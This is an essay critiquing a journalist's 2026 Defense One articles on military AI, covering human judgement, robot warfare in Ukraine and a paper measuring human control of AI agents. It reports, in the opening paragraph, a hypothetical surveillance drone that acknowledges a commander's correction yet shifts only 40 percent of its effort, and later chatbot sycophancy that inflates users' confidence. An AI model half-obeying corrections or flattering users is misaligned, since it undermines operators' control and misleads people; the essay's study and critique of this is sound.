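Tucker writes that "the researchers found" that agents can absorb corrections or resist an operator's assessment, but Sahoo's paper reports no such finding. It proposes a way to measure human control and tries it out on an invented mission. One measure divides the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the operator wanted. In the mission, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target, so it scores 0.4. Five other measures cover things like how far the agent's beliefs differ from the operator's,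 and the lowest of the six scores becomes the overall grade for human control.

It's a sensible idea, and the failures Sahoo describes may well be real. But they come from planning, using tools and working for long periods, which any capable agent does, whoever trained it.

Tucker linked to all three papers, so readers can check them. His description of WarClaw relies on Saltsman and a company statement. He quotes no soldier who has used it and no outside expert, and this is the weakest of his spring 2026 stories on AI.

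### Worse judgement or killer robots?

A week earlier, on 25 March, Defense One had run the most argumentative of these pieces, "The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots; it's worse human judgement". Editors often write headlines, so the contrast in this one may not be Tucker's. He opens by writing that the debate about lethal autonomy "obscures a deeper danger", which is that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction.

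His case has two steps. The first is that relying on AI makes people worse at thinking, and he cites recent research for it:

- One paper warns that language models make their users think alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author at the University of Southern California, told Tucker that this could discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that catch rare exceptions.
- Researchers at Wharton reported that people who use these models check the results less and less, and go along with the AI even when they know it is wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender".
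- A Princeton team found that a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

Tucker says the first paper appeared in *Cell*, but his link goes to *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a journal from the same publisher that mostly carries reviews and opinion articles. The paper is therefore weaker support than a new experiment in *Cell* would be. The results may also apply to a military headquarters, but that is an inference, since he mentions no study of soldiers or intelligence analysts.

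Second, Tucker argues that the Pentagon isn't doing much about it. His evidence for this is thin. A former senior military official who had worked on putting AI into combat settings told him that, given the rush, "maybe that hasn't been put in place", and guessed that the AI companies had one or two people on site to help users, if any. Tucker's evidence on the pressure of war is stronger, because there the official can draw on experience. After two weeks of fighting, a force has worked through its list of targets and commanders want more of them, fast.

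Two named or better-placed sources strengthen the reporting. Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO said that people must remain able to criticise what AI shows them, though he said it in a Defense One interview series, so this evidence came from the publication itself. An Anthropic official said the company had never validated Claude for compiling target lists. Its staff had learned only afterwards that the military had used Claude to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

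A 2020 essay for Brookings, a Washington think tank, made an earlier version of this argument. It argued that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes human judgement more valuable in war. Tucker had already made the point about prediction in everyday life in *The Naked Future*. If the essay is right, a tool that supplies predictions but wears down judgement damages the ability the military can least do without.

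None of this shows that killer robots are the smaller problem. According to unnamed sources cited in Defense One, Anthropic's executives say they cannot guarantee that their models will act safely in lethal situations without meaningful human supervision. Arkin thought there was no way to give machines human moral reasoning any time soon. A colleague may catch an analyst's misreading of a report before anyone fires, but an autonomous weapon attacks before anyone can check its choice.

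The two dangers are also connected. The most popular safeguard against autonomous weapons is to have a person approve each attack, but that approval isn't worth much if the person has many attacks to review, little time and a habit of trusting the machine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* connects the same two ideas in its title. Tucker's evidence is a good reason to worry more about autonomous weapons, but he uses it to shift attention away from them.

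### Surrendering to robots in Ukraine

Tucker's 15 April story in Defense One is about how far robot warfare has advanced. The day before, President Zelensky had posted a video about a July 2025 skirmish in which Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian robots. Zelensky gave few details, so Tucker went back to what Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had written at the time.

According to the brigade, flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked a Russian position. Another robot was approaching the wrecked dugout when the survivors said they were surrendering. Drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner. The brigade said it used no infantry and lost nobody. Tucker makes clear that this is the brigade's account of its own success, but he offers no independent confirmation. He also doesn't break down Zelensky's claim of more than 22,000 robot missions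 in three months, so it isn't clear how many were attacks.

The "robots" here are mostly remote-controlled. An operator can generally fly only one first-person-view drone at a time, though the drone can reach set points, circle and reconnect after briefly losing signal by itself. Ground robots are harder to operate. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told reporters that Ukraine had experimented with letting them navigate by themselves, but that he didn't think it was reliable yet. Their operators must therefore watch them constantly and stay in touch with whoever is flying the drones overhead. Jamming blocks GPS, so since 2023 Ukraine has been testing systems that navigate by comparing camera images with the terrain.

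The Russians in the dugout surrendered to people, in other words, who happened to be somewhere else.

Russia uses robots in large numbers too, mainly as one-way attack drones but sometimes to evacuate the wounded. Its Lancet drones match camera images to stored maps on their final approach. Tucker writes that this works well enough because Russian forces care less about hitting the right target. He gives no source for that claim, so it seems to be his own judgement. It also illustrates the killer-robot problem, because a weapon is much easier to automate when its owner doesn't care whom it hits.

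Ukraine wants one operator to oversee a fleet of drones and still trust it to hit the intended target. Captain Max Maslii, of a Ukrainian anti-aircraft brigade, told Tucker that people would then build the drones, position them, look after the systems that manage them and "turn them on". Tucker doesn't ask who would then choose the targets.
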